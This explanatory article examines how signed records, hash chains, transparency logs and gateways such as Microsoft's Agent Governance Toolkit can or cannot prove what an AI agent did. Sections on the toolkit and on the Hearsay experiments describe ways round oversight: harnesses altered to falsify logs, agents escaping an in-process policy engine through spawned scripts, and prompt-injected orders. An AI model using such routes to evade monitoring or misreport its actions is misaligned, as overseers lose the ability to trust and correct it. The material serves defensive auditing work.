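# Sender-Side and Receiver-Side Attestation of AI Agent Behaviour

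## The parties, the records and the signatures

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Many of these actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or placing an order, end at a service that another organisation runs. The organisation that runs the agent can record what its own controls allowed or stopped, and the organisation that runs the service can record what arrived. Once either of them signs its record with a cryptographic key, the record becomes an attestation, which is a signed claim that others can check for origin and later alteration. Sender-side attestation uses a key held by the agent, by the organisation that runs it, or by a component under that organisation's control. Receiver-side attestation uses the receiving organisation's own key and covers what that organisation observed.

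Interest in signed records of agent actions comes from disputes over what an agent did. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) proposes a format for these records. It starts from the problem that the party that ran the agent usually answers such questions from its own logs. Whether a signature improves on this depends on who holds the key and what the key holder could see.

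### Who takes part

Suppose a school pays a software company to run a purchasing agent, and the agent orders forty chairs from a furniture supplier. The software company is the deployer, the organisation that controls the environment the agent runs in. The school is the owner, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. The supplier is the receiver. Some authors call the deployer the "operator", including Figuera (2026) in *Notarized Agents*, a preprint that assumes agents run on hosted infrastructure outside the owner's control.

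Months later, an auditor or arbitrator who had no part in the order may have to work out who asked for what. By then the live services may be gone, or one of the disputing parties may control them, so this reviewer has to work offline from whatever evidence somebody preserved. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a system designed for such a reviewer.

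One organisation can fill two of these roles. A bank that runs its own treasury agent is both deployer and owner. A company whose agent calls the company's own stock database is both deployer and receiver, so its two records of the call come from the same organisation and don't independently confirm each other, however many signatures they carry. Roles also change along a chain of calls. If the furniture supplier passes the order to its own agent, which books a haulier, the supplier is the receiver in the first call and the deployer in the second.

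*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several may agree on rules for a shared environment, or agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The deployer can inspect and control the whole exchange on its own only in the first case.

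### One call, step by step

The model only produces text, which names a tool and gives its arguments, for example an order tool with a product code and a quantity. The surrounding program, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, turns that text into an action and returns the result to the model for its next step. The deployer can observe this stage directly, and so can the model's vendor if the deployer rents the model as a remote service. The owner learns about it from whatever the deployer passes on.

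The deployer then runs a policy check, code that compares the proposed call with a set of rules (such as a spending limit or a list of permitted tools) and allows the call, refuses it or holds it until a person approves. If the check refuses the call, it goes no further and the supplier never learns of it.

A call that passes may then go through a gateway, a component between the agent and outside services that checks and forwards calls and, in some products, signs a record of each. How much a gateway can record depends on what it reads. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for the format of such calls. The project's release post for its July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), prints a sample request with the method, "tools/call", and the tool's name, "search", in the headers and the search term, "otters", in the body. The new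 version requires those two headers so that gateways can route and authorise calls without parsing the body. This saves computation and time. However, a gateway that reads only the headers can record that the agent used the order tool but not whether it ordered forty chairs or four hundred, because the quantity is in the body.

Some actions never reach a gateway. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a separate component that must sign every agent call that needs a credential, so it can record each one without monitoring the whole operating system. Editing a local file needs no credential, but the agent's own runtime can report the edit. The component labels that entry as runtime-reported because it came from the software under scrutiny.

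The request crosses a network between the gateway and the supplier. Ordinary encryption still lets the carriers see that two machines exchanged data and roughly how much. Alshammari and Bahsi do not trust this network. They assume that messages may arrive late, twice, altered or not at all, and in their scheme they do not treat a successful transmission as evidence of receipt.

The supplier's server receives the request, checks the credential, enters the order in its database and sends a response back to the harness. The supplier can observe the request as it arrived and how its server handled it, but not the school's instruction, the policy check or the other suppliers the agent tried first.

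### Hashes and signatures

All the schemes for recording such a call use a few cryptographic tools, the simplest of which is the hash. A hash function turns any string of bytes into a short value of fixed length; SHA-256, the usual choice, gives 256 bits. The same input always gives the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. A party that keeps only the hash of an order can therefore tell later whether a copy of the order differs from the original by even one digit. The hash doesn't show who computed it or when.

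A hash depends on the exact bytes of a record, so two programs that write the same order with the fields in a different sequence will produce different hashes. Record formats therefore fix one canonical way of writing the data. Toraman requires a verifier to rewrite the record it received in canonical form and to reject it, without repairing it, if the result differs from the original by even one byte.

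To make digital signatures, a signer holds a private key and publishes the matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over particular bytes, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches those bytes. A successful check shows that someone with access to the private key signed the bytes and that they have not changed since.

Linking a key to an organisation requires separate steps. Alshammari and Bahsi expect organisations to establish who holds a key before authorising it, to keep dated records of which key belonged to whom, and to preserve old public keys after replacing them. The reviewer must also obtain the keys' fingerprints through a channel that the disputing parties cannot tamper with. Their prototype does not automate issuing, replacing or revoking keys, and it treats the supplied list of keys as correct. A date inside a signed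 record must also be taken on trust, because the signer wrote it.

A signature also doesn't show that the signed bytes are true. If the deployer's gateway signs "40 chairs" when the agent ordered 400, the signature still verifies. Even an honest record may claim less than it appears to. In Toraman's format, the value EXECUTED means that the deployer's side dispatched or attempted the action, but leaves open whether anything happened at the other end. What each side's record can support depends on the signer's position in the exchange. Evidence about the software that held the key requires remote attestation, which is hardware-backed evidence of what a machine has loaded.

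### Hash chains

A signature protects only one record, so a deployer could leave out an embarrassing one. A hash chain makes some omissions detectable. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so changing or removing a record in the middle breaks the link to its successor. In Toraman's version, the records also carry sequence numbers starting at 0, and a verifier must reject a set that starts later or skips a number.

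A signed chain of records can still be cut short or rewritten. Removing records from the end breaks no link, so a chain that stops at record 90 looks the same whether or not records 91 to 95 ever existed. A reader who has a checkpoint, a signed note of the latest record, can detect the cut, but a party that withholds the last records can withhold the checkpoint too. Whoever holds the signing key can also go back to record 50, write a different one, and sign a new chain from there. Each version is valid on its own, so only someone who holds a trace of both can tell that there are two.

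The design in *Agent Authenticator* leaves such traces with outsiders by attaching the latest hash in the sender's log chain to every call. The furniture supplier therefore automatically receives a fingerprint of the log at the time of the order, and a later rewrite of earlier records would not match it. An administrator on the host can still switch the component off, but a regular signed heartbeat makes the interruption detectable.

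### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

Checking a chain means having all of it, which is awkward when the log is long or when the other entries concern other customers. A Merkle tree lets someone prove that one entry belongs to a set without showing the rest. Take a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, where C is the chair order, and write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two values end to end:

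- Hash each entry: a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D).
- Hash the results in pairs: ab = H(a ‖ b) and cd = H(c ‖ d).
- Hash the pair: root = H(ab ‖ cd).

The log operator signs the root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator gives the reviewer two values, d and ab. The reviewer already has C and hashes it to get c, joins c with d and hashes them to get cd, then joins ab with cd and hashes again. If the result equals the signed root, C was in the tree. If someone had changed forty chairs to four hundred in C, c would differ, and so would cd and the resulting root. The reviewer receives only two hash values, not the text of A, B or D.

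Those two values, with C's position in the tree, are the inclusion proof. Its length grows with the number of levels: three hashes for eight entries, about twenty for a million. (Deployed logs also put a different marker byte in front of entries and of pairs before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.)

### Transparency logs and witnesses

A transparency log is a public record, usually a Merkle tree, that its operator may only add to. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. The operator periodically signs the tree's current root and size to produce a signed checkpoint. Alshammari and Bahsi count continuity between two checkpoints as a separate check. In the small tree, the root was ab when the log held only A and B. A reader who kept ab and now receives cd can compute H(ab ‖ cd) and compare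 it with the new root. A match confirms that the new log contains the old one unchanged.

A dishonest operator could still keep two trees, one with the chair order and one without, and show the first to the school and the second to the auditor. Every signature and proof would verify for both. Engineers call this equivocation. The remedy is a witness, an independent party that co-signs a checkpoint only after confirming that it extends the last one the witness saw. Readers who require co-signatures from enough of the same witnesses can then rely on seeing the same history. Figuera traces the idea to CoSi, a protocol that Syta and colleagues published in 2016.

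A witness offers protection only if it is independent of whoever runs the log, and cryptography cannot guarantee that. In their prototype, Alshammari and Bahsi give the log and the witness different keys but put both under the same administration, and they list real independence as something a deployment has to provide. This kind of witness also cannot confirm what an agent did, because it observes only successive states of the log.

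### SCITT and the status of the drafts

Several of the agent proposals build on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops the internet's technical standards. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the architecture and became RFC 9943, on the IETF's Standards Track, in June 2026.

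An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service authenticates the submitter, verifies the signature, applies its published registration policy, adds the statement to its log and returns a signed proof that the log contains it. Anyone who trusts the service's key can check that proof offline, and an auditor with access to the log can replay the entire log. The service does not need to interpret the statement, which may be encrypted.

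SCITT calls the returned proof a "receipt", but most writers on agents use that word for the signed record of the action itself. Toraman warns that the two are different objects from different producers. In the chair example, the deployer or the supplier would sign the record of the order, and the transparency service would sign the proof that it had logged that record.

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can make false statements and that registration proves only that an issuer produced them. Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others. An order that nobody submits leaves no gap in the tree, so the log cannot guarantee completeness, the property that a set of records omits no relevant action.

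The RFC covers only software supply chains. Individuals have extended it to agents in their own Internet-Drafts, which have much lower standing. According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page, anyone can write an Internet-Draft, the opinions in it are the author's alone, and it has no formal status. A draft gains standing if, for instance, a working group adopts it or the IETF approves it as an RFC. To adopt a draft, the working group has to reach consensus in a call for adoption, and the draft then takes a name beginning "draft-ietf". The SCITT architecture followed this route. It began as draft-birkholz-scitt-architecture, and the working group's version by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2025) had reached revision 22 before it became an RFC.

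Toraman's text has not taken the first of those steps. Its header gives the intended status as "Standards Track", but this is only what Toraman hopes for, and the IETF's tracker lists no intended status. Emirdag (2026), *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, is also an individual draft. It expires on 15 October 2026, because a draft is valid for at most six months. Revisions can also change a draft's substance. Toraman's second version, of August 2026, corrects two factual errors in the first and tightens the rules for a valid record, so some records that were valid under the first version no longer are. Toraman's reference software does not yet write all the fields that RFC 9943 requires, so a conforming transparency service may refuse its records.

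## What each side's record of one order can prove

Company A runs its own purchasing agent, so A is both deployer and owner. The agent orders bearings from company B. B ships 1,000 of them, and A refuses to pay for 900. A's signed log has one entry for the order, with a quantity of 100, while the order in B's database is for 1,000. A offers its log to an arbitrator as proof that B received an order for 100. The arbitrator finds that the log has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain.

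### One log, two histories

Two histories fit that log. In the first, h₁, an order for 100 reached B, and someone at B later changed it to 1,000. In the second, h₂, the order that reached B's server was already for 1,000, even though A's log entry has 100. Write L for A's log with its signatures, o for the quantity in the order as it reached B, and k for A's public key. Any check V that uses only A's material is a function of L and k:

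- L(h₁) = L(h₂) = L
- o(h₁) = 100 and o(h₂) = 1,000
- V(L, k) therefore gives the same answer in both histories.

The answer "B received 100" is wrong in h₂, and "B received 1,000" is wrong in h₁, so a check that is never wrong has to leave the question open. A stronger signature scheme or a better check makes no difference, because V starts from the same bytes in both cases.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a lemma of this kind for audits. The preprint classifies claims such as "a person approves every external email" as supported, contradicted or undecidable. If the same records fit one history where the claim holds and another where it fails, a sound rule must return "undecidable". In Zhao's model, the audited party can leave actions out of its records but can't record actions it never took, so the model excludes the false quantities possible in the bearings case.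 The lemma still holds when false quantities are allowed, because its proof requires only that the two histories have identical records, and allowing false quantities only adds more histories that fit those records.

*How processes learn* (Chandy and Misra, 1985) studies what one process in a distributed system can find out about the others from its own state alone. Its central concept is "isomorphism" between computations, which roughly means that a given process cannot tell them apart.

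The argument holds only if both histories are possible. It does not apply if an arbitrator has grounds to rule one out or obtains evidence that would differ between them.

### How the log and the order come apart

The second history does not require fraud. It can come about in at least four ways.

The agent may use a path that nobody monitors. Suppose it sends the order for 100 through A's gateway, the request times out, and the agent tries again through B's web shop, this time for 1,000. The gateway's log is correct, but it contains only the order for 100. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, has the same limitation because its recorder does not capture actions that bypass the gateway.

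The logger may also write a false record in the first place. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a harness for coding agents, and then made aider falsify what it wrote. Aider left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28. SWE-agent, another coding harness, left gaps in its records without being made to. It accepts one tool call per turn, and when the model sent several at once, it rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, the records of 19 of 28 runs were missing tool calls that SWE-agent had rejected, either for this reason or because an argument was invalid. Most harnesses did much better. Of the 365 unaltered records that Dai and colleagues checked, 33 would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those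 came from SWE-agent. These were short coding tasks, so the rates are weak evidence about purchasing agents, but a purchasing agent's harness could omit a rejected call in the same way.

The order can also change after A logs it. A's gateway may log an order for 100 bearings and pass it to a connector that translates it into B's format. If the connector wrongly assumes that A counts in packs of ten, it sends B an order for 1,000 single bearings. The log entry then correctly records what the gateway forwarded, but not what B received.

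Finally, A's log may be missing an entry. For example, the agent orders 100 and later amends the order to 1,000, but the log A submits omits the amendment. In a case Zhao constructed for teaching, a signed and chained agent log passes verification even though it lists three external emails with attachments and the firm's mail gateway recorded four.

A checkpoint held by an outsider can reveal deletions only among the entries it covers. In *CATP* (2026), an evaluation of a local authorisation and audit system, an auditor with a checkpoint at entry 400 of a 600-entry log could detect that someone had cut the log back to 350 entries, but not a deletion confined to the last 200. If A never wrote the entry, even an up-to-date checkpoint can't reveal the omission, because the omission changes neither the signed entries nor the checkpoints made from them.

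Some definitions combine these protections. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines "agent nonrepudiation" as having an entry for every action of a designated kind, which neither the agent nor its operator can later deny or alter unnoticed. The paper lists a hash chain as one way to achieve this, but a chain doesn't ensure that every action has an entry.

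Reading one record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. Dai and colleagues made one change to a copy of each of 115 records, then asked models and a human panel whether the records they saw had been tampered with. The model that best distinguished altered copies from originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another model flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. The human panel flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

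### What B's record leaves open

The same argument applies to B's record. Two histories can differ only in what happened inside A. In one, A's policy check compared the order with a spending limit and a manager approved the order. In the other, A had switched the check off. B received the same bytes in both, so its record is the same, and neither party can use it to show whether A followed its own rules.

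B's record also can't establish which model chose the quantity, or why. It doesn't include an earlier attempt to order 5,000 that A's gateway blocked, or orders the agent placed with other suppliers. A's request might name the model or the approving manager, but B's record shows only that A's side supplied that name.

Figuera, who argues for records signed by the receiver, accepts these limits and expects owners to keep the agent's own traces of prompts and reasoning as well. Figuera notes that an owner who finds no receiver records can't tell whether the agent was idle or acted somewhere that doesn't produce them.

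B may also be lying. It has a motive to claim the larger order, which would let it sell 900 more bearings, and it can enter 1,000 in its database and sign the entry. That signature would verify just as A's does. Figuera acknowledges that a service can collude with the deployer to sign false records, or sign an old event again as new. Without other evidence, B's record is no stronger as proof than A's log.

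By comparing the two records, the arbitrator can see that they differ but not why. The fault could lie in A's logger, the connector or B's database. Similarly, in Zhao's email case, the send may have bypassed the log, the log may have lost the entry, or a human may have used the agent's account. Zhao treats responsibility as undecidable until another record, such as an identifier for the program that sent the email, settles it.

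### Signing the log and signing the order

A's signatures so far cover entries in A's own log. A could instead sign the order itself and send B the signature with it. Alshammari and Bahsi treat these as separate pieces of evidence, with the sender's signature covering the message and the log's signature covering a checkpoint of the log. For the bearings, signing the order would work as follows:

1. A's software writes the order in canonical form, with A as buyer, B as supplier, an order number, a date and a quantity of 1,000.
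2. It signs those bytes with A's private key.
3. It sends B the order and the signature.
4. B checks the signature against A's public key, rejects the order if the check fails, and otherwise stores both.

Months later, B gives the stored order and signature to the arbitrator, who repeats the check. B doesn't have to sign anything, and the arbitrator doesn't have to trust B's database, because B couldn't have produced A's signature. The signature rules out any history in which A's key signed only an order for 100. A's log entry still verifies, but it conflicts with an order signed by A's key.

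If A signs the message before the faulty connector changes the quantity, the signature won't match the altered order, and B can refuse it before shipping anything. If A signs afterwards, B keeps proof that A's key signed an order for 1,000.

Ordinary web security doesn't give B this. The two ends of an encrypted connection share the keys that protect the data, so B could fabricate a transcript. An API key doesn't help either, because A sends it to B with the request, and B could attach the same key to a request it made up.

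B can prove that someone used A's key, but not whether a manager authorised the order or a thief had stolen the key. If the signed bytes lack an order number, B could present one order as two, and if they lack B's name, another supplier could claim that the order was meant for them. (The signed messages in Alshammari and Bahsi's prototype include an identifier for the receiver.) B could also withhold a later signed correction that reduced the quantity to 100.

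The signature helps A much less. Alshammari and Bahsi count a sender's signature as evidence of who wrote a message, but not of receipt or delivery. A could sign an order for 100 today and never send it, so A's copy does not prove what B received.

Sender-side evidence can therefore be useful to outsiders. The signatures in A's private log give B almost no help, but a signed order that B holds is about the best evidence B could have of what A sent. It is persuasive because A made it and it counts against A. A's own controls still cannot verify what B received, because B holds the evidence needed to do so.

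### Different messages to different receivers

Suppose A's agent sends B a signed order, number 7731, for 1,000 bearings. It also sends the shipment's insurer a signed version of order 7731 for only 100 bearings, which lowers the premium. Both signatures verify. B and the insurer each keep a complete and accurate record of what they received, and neither has any sign that the two versions differ.

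This is equivocation again, but by a sender towards its receivers rather than by the operator of a log. It need not be deliberate, because a language model that writes each message from scratch may give two receivers different numbers.

B can't detect it alone, because B's record is the same whether the insurer's copy has 1,000 or 100. Under a rule in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026), a record from one receiver cannot confirm delivery to another, even when both deliveries have the same instruction number and content hash. The rule fits this case, although the paper concerns instructions to stop or restrict agents rather than orders. The paper is an individual Internet-Draft with no formal standing.

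So B and the insurer have to compare what they received. They would then have two messages signed by A with the same order number and different quantities, and anyone with A's public key could verify the contradiction. Without a shared order number, A could say the messages were for two separate orders. Comparing hashes of the whole messages wouldn't work, because each message is addressed to a different receiver, so the hashes would differ even if the quantities matched. Abak allows a hash over agreed fields, which here could be the order number, the product and the quantity.

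The two receivers could use a public log to compare the versions A sent them. However, A could register both versions, each with a valid inclusion proof, so somebody would still have to compare the entries. In practice, the harder problem may be that B and the insurer don't know about each other or don't want to share commercial terms.

### Matching evidence to claims

The statement "A's agent ordered 100 bearings and stayed within its limits" combines several claims, some of which can be true while others are false. Abak distinguishes seven facts about one control instruction, from the decision to issue it to the observed effect, and doesn't treat evidence of one as evidence of a later one. Toraman's second version makes a similar distinction, after reviewers found that "real-world outcome" in the first version covered three claims: whether a named person authorised the action beforehand,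 what a downstream machine reported, and whether the physical effect occurred.

Applied to the bearings, the main claims need the following evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A evaluated its rule on this order | The version of the rule, the exact order checked and the result, from a source the reader has reason to trust about A's systems | Whether A sent the order that it checked |
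| A sent B an order for 1,000 | The order with A's signature on it, held by B | Who at A authorised it, and whether someone had stolen the key |
| B received an order for 1,000 | B's signed acknowledgement of the exact order, or B's copy of the order signed by A | When it arrived, and whether B acted on it |
| The effect occurred: 1,000 bearings arrived | An observation of the result, such as a carrier's delivery record or an independent stock count | Which order caused the delivery |
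| A's agent did nothing else | Records covering every route by which the agent could act, from parties that A does not control | Any route that nobody recorded |

For the first claim, the record must contain the details the rule depends on. Zhao describes a case in which the agent's chat interface logged a user's confirmation of an email, but the authorisation server held no approval for that recipient and attachment. The confirmation did not satisfy the firm's policy. Likewise, a manager's click on "approve bearings order" doesn't show that the manager approved 1,000 bearings.

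Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes a way for outsiders to check such a decision. Separate authorities each sign one fact that the rule depends on and tie it to a particular request. A fixed policy then gives the same result for anyone who runs it on those facts. For instance, A's bank could sign a statement that A had enough credit for this order, and B could rerun that part of the decision. However, the signature would show only that the bank had made the statement. A's credit could also run out between the check and the order, so Salfeld-Nebgen gives every statement an expiry time.

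A often receives no acknowledgement to support the third claim. The order may have been lost or delayed, or B may have received it and lost or suppressed the evidence. Abak would let A record that a deadline passed without an acknowledgement, but not that B never received the order. A success code from B's server is also weak evidence if B hasn't signed the response, because A's log entry about it is again only A's word.

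The last claim is the hardest to prove because it covers everything the agent might have done. If the record of approvals is complete, one authenticated order above the limit with no recorded approval disproves the claim that a person approved every such order. No number of approved orders can prove it, because the agent could also have placed an unapproved order that wasn't recorded. Zhao shows that supporting this kind of claim requires evidence that would reveal any violating action.

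### Evidence and assumptions that get past the argument

The most direct evidence comes from B, either as the order signed by A or as an acknowledgement signed by B. If both organisations sign the same exchange, each holds evidence the other cannot later disown.

A third party can also record the agent's actions at a point the agent cannot avoid. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the harness that recorded its traffic with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. They compared the ledger with the harness's own record in both directions to find missing and invented entries. In their cleanest test, they fixed the rules in advance and made the logging proxy the only way out of the network. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented entries flagged none of the 84 clean records. This is strong evidence that a second record can expose alterations,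 although the test ran in a sandbox whose operator Dai and colleagues assumed was honest.

They tested that assumption by retrieving the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, which matched the ledger byte for byte. In the bearings dispute, the provider's copy could show whether the model's output specified 100 or 1,000, but not what reached B, because the connector runs after the model has finished.

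Another of their tests shows the same limit. A modified harness changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the ledger of model traffic, so the ledger contained the false result too. The exit codes of the test processes exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. A record made close to the effect is harder to falsify, and for an order, that is a record made at B's server.

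Whether a second record counts as independent depends on who is checking it. Zhao counts a mail gateway run by another team in the same firm as an independent writer. An internal auditor checking on the agent's team may accept that, but B has little reason to trust A's IT department more than A's purchasing department. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise argues that running an append-only log inside the operator's trust domain does not remove the need to trust the operator. Abak also does not infer independence from a different process name, service label or signing key.

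The alternative is to add an assumption that excludes h₂. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests, as future work, trusted hardware that proves the gateway ran a known build. This would make the gateway harder to bypass, but it would not rule out attacks on the hardware's keys or cover paths outside the hardware's boundary. A connector beyond that boundary could still turn 100 into 1,000. An arbitrator who trusts A's logger and everything between the log and B's server can conclude from L that B received 100. In that case, A's signature only protects the log against later changes, and the rest of the conclusion depends on the arbitrator's trust.

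## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and gateways run by the deployer

A deployer's controls can stop a bad order before it is sent, but they cannot verify what the supplier received. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) is a set of such controls, announced as an open-source project at the start of April 2026. Microsoft labels it a public preview, so details may change.

### How the toolkit handles a call

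*Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026), a post by the toolkit's creator, shows how to add the toolkit to Microsoft's framework for building agents as middleware, which is code that the framework runs around each tool call. If company A's purchasing agent used the toolkit this way, the framework would pass an order for 1,000 bearings to the toolkit's policy engine before running the order tool. If one of A's rules forbids the call, the toolkit raises an error and the tool never runs. If a rule requires approval, the call waits for a person to approve it. Otherwise the tool runs and sends the order to B. The toolkit records the call and the decision in a hash-chained audit log.

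An example policy in *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a Microsoft post on the architecture, limits an agent to 100 calls a minute and requires two people to approve any deletion within 30 minutes. Siddique's sample loan agent has three tools, but its list of permitted tools omits the one that approves small loans. The toolkit would therefore block an attempt to approve a loan, whatever led the model to make it.

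### What the red-team figures measure

The project's May 2026 README, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, gave a policy violation rate of 26.67% for safety instructions in the prompt and 0.00% for the toolkit. Microsoft's April post, *Securing MCP*, describes the internal test behind the first figure. Microsoft ran 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid, and matched them to ten categories of agent risk from OWASP, a software security foundation. The post doesn't give the number of violations, and both 12 of 45 and 16 of 60 come to 26.67%. Microsoft describes the result as more than one in four adversarial scenarios, which suggests 12 of 45. With only 45 adversarial prompts, the 95% confidence interval would be about 16% to 41% even if they were a random sample of attacks, which they aren't.

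The first rate measures how often a model broke rules that existed only as instructions in its prompt. Microsoft reasonably concludes that such instructions are not a security boundary. The 0.00% is less informative. A deterministic rule engine always blocks a forbidden call that its rules cover, so this score mostly confirms that the rules covered the forbidden actions in the test. It doesn't measure how often an attacker could do harm with calls that the rules permit.

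Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives an example of this. If the policy allows an agent to read a database and post on Slack, the agent can post the customer list in a public channel, because the toolkit evaluates each call separately. In April, Microsoft listed as future work a feature that compares an agent's actions with a plan declared in advance. Siddique's post, a month later, includes code for it.

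Neither rate measures what an outside service received. By June, Microsoft had removed the 26.67% figure from the README, which is reproduced in Gitpedia's *Agent governance toolkit* (2026). The June text instead cites published attacks on models, and it calls the actions that the toolkit denies "structurally impossible". That description is fair when a call reaches the toolkit and the policy forbids it.

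### Attempts, outcomes and settings

According to Microsoft, the audit log records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded in the outside world. In Microsoft's example, a web service returns a success code with stale data, and the log entry reads "action allowed, executed". Microsoft's *Securing MCP* seems to contradict this by listing "execution outcome" among the things the log records, but the two descriptions are compatible if "outcome" means whatever the tool returned to the agent. For the bearings order, the recorded outcome would then be that A's connector reported success, and B's database could still have an order for either quantity.

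Microsoft plans to let users register checks that run after an action and inspect its effect. Such a check could query B's system and store the answer in A's log, which would help A catch a faulty connector early. However, if B doesn't sign the answer, an outsider still has to trust A to have recorded it accurately.

The toolkit can also reconstruct the evidence behind a decision and give the result a "completeness score", which Siddique defines as how much evidence was available for the reconstruction. A call that never passed through the toolkit would not lower the score, so a high score does not mean that every action was recorded.

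The meaning of a log entry also depends on the settings. If a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any policy files, the toolkit allows every action, and the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". However, if the policy engine fails during a check, it denies the call. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* adds that a tool registered under an unexpected name can escape rules that refer to tools by name. For production, Microsoft recommends a strict mode, which denies any action that no rule permits. An arbitrator who finds "allowed" next to an order would need to know which policy and mode were in force.

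The threat model covers four boundaries: between people and agents, between agents, between agents and their tools, and between agents and the systems that build and release software. Microsoft rates the boundary between agents and their tools as the riskiest. Its example of repudiation, the security term for denying an action afterwards, is a user or agent that denies having taken a high-risk action, and the remedies include the audit trail. The audit trail suits a deployer investigating its own staff and software, but it doesn't help B if A itself denies the order, because A administers the log.

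### Ways around a library

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that calls can escape this kind of control. Their preprint, *AgentKernel*, proposes an operating-system layer for agents and makes two objections to toolkits like Microsoft's.

The toolkit's policy engine runs in the same process as the agent, so an attacker who gets code running in that process may be able to change the policy engine, skip it or alter its log. The toolkit's check on a tool call also covers only the call's parameters, while the tool may start other programs that do something else. Suppose A's policy lets the agent run a script that checks stock levels, but an attacker has modified the script to also start a program that orders bearings through B's web shop. The toolkit's log would contain the permitted call to run the stock check but not the order.

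Zou and colleagues propose to tie each permission to system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file or a network connection, and to monitor every program a tool starts. They list a diagnosis, an architecture, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems as their contributions, but no experiment in which an agent bypasses Microsoft's toolkit. Their objection to the design is still sound, because Microsoft concedes the main premise. It acknowledges in the README that the policy engine and the agents "share the same process boundary", and recommends running each agent in its own container.

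A container limits the damage an agent can do to the rest of the machine, but it does not separate the agent from a policy engine inside the same container. mosiddi describes separating them by running the policy engine in a second container next to the agent's. A would also have to block every other route out of the agent's container, or the modified script could still reach B directly.

Zou and colleagues' design would let A control its agent more firmly, but B would have no better evidence against A, because A would also run the kernel.

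### Stopping an action beforehand

The strongest argument for the toolkit is that it can stop an order before B sees it. If A's rules cap orders at 200 bearings, the toolkit can block an order for 1,000. B can sign a receipt only after the order arrives. That may be soon enough for bearings, which A can cancel or send back, but if A emails customer data to B, the data has already leaked by the time B signs. B can refuse requests too, but it doesn't know A's budget or which manager has to approve a large order.

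The check is also fast. Microsoft reports that evaluating the rules takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, but cautions that this excludes signatures and network delays. It expects 5 to 50 milliseconds for each governed exchange between agents on different machines. A deployer has good reason to accept that delay regardless of what records its suppliers keep.

The toolkit is weaker as a source of proof for outsiders. Microsoft's README lists "Can you prove what happened?" among the questions the toolkit should answer, but the records it describes cover the active policy, the agent's request and the reason for the decision, all of which are on A's side.

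### Moving the signing key out of the agent

Outsiders can rely on these records only if someone signs them, and the value of the signature depends on where the key is kept. In *Mediator Receipts*, Waldrep distinguishes three locations: the agent's process, a separate process run by the same deployer, and an organisation outside the deployment. Waldrep develops Pipelock, a firewall that filters an agent's traffic and signs receipts for it, and so has a personal and perhaps commercial stake in the comparison.

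If the agent's process holds the key, whoever takes over the agent can probably sign with it. Waldrep gives the example of a validly signed receipt that records a refusal when the agent in fact got access. Waldrep considers records signed this way good enough for debugging, but not for an auditor who suspects the agent.

Pipelock runs in a separate process from the agent. It checks each request the agent sends, forwards or blocks it, and signs a receipt with a key that the agent never holds. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page might still get the agent to order 1,000 bearings, but the agent could not then forge a Pipelock receipt for 100. A can therefore investigate its own agent without relying on the agent's account of what it did. However, Waldrep concedes that if A runs Pipelock under the same operating-system user as the agent, the receipts are no better than ones the agent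 signs.

B gains much less from the move, because A administers both processes and could reconfigure the gateway, replace it or use its key directly. Waldrep has published several verifiers so that outsiders can check whether a receipt is "honest". The verifiers check only the signatures, the hash chain and whether the totals claimed for a set of receipts match the receipts themselves, so a receipt with a false quantity could pass.

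*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) also gives the key to a separate local service. Each receipt has an identifier, the tool's name, a hash of the arguments, a hash of the result, a time and the service's signature. The hashes make these receipts more useful to B, which can hash the order it received and compare that with the hash of the arguments. A match means that A's signing service and B have the same bytes. This works only if the service hashes the order in the form B receives, so a connector that later translates the order into B's format would break the comparison. The hash of the result commits A to a particular response, but B has not signed that response.

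Gupta tested the design in 150 episodes, but the results are hard to use because the figures conflict. Gupta claims a 12.4% reduction in the time needed to detect misbehaviour, compared with ordinary log monitoring, but the reported average fell from 21.8 to 11.9 seconds, a reduction of 45%.

### A gateway receipt, field by field

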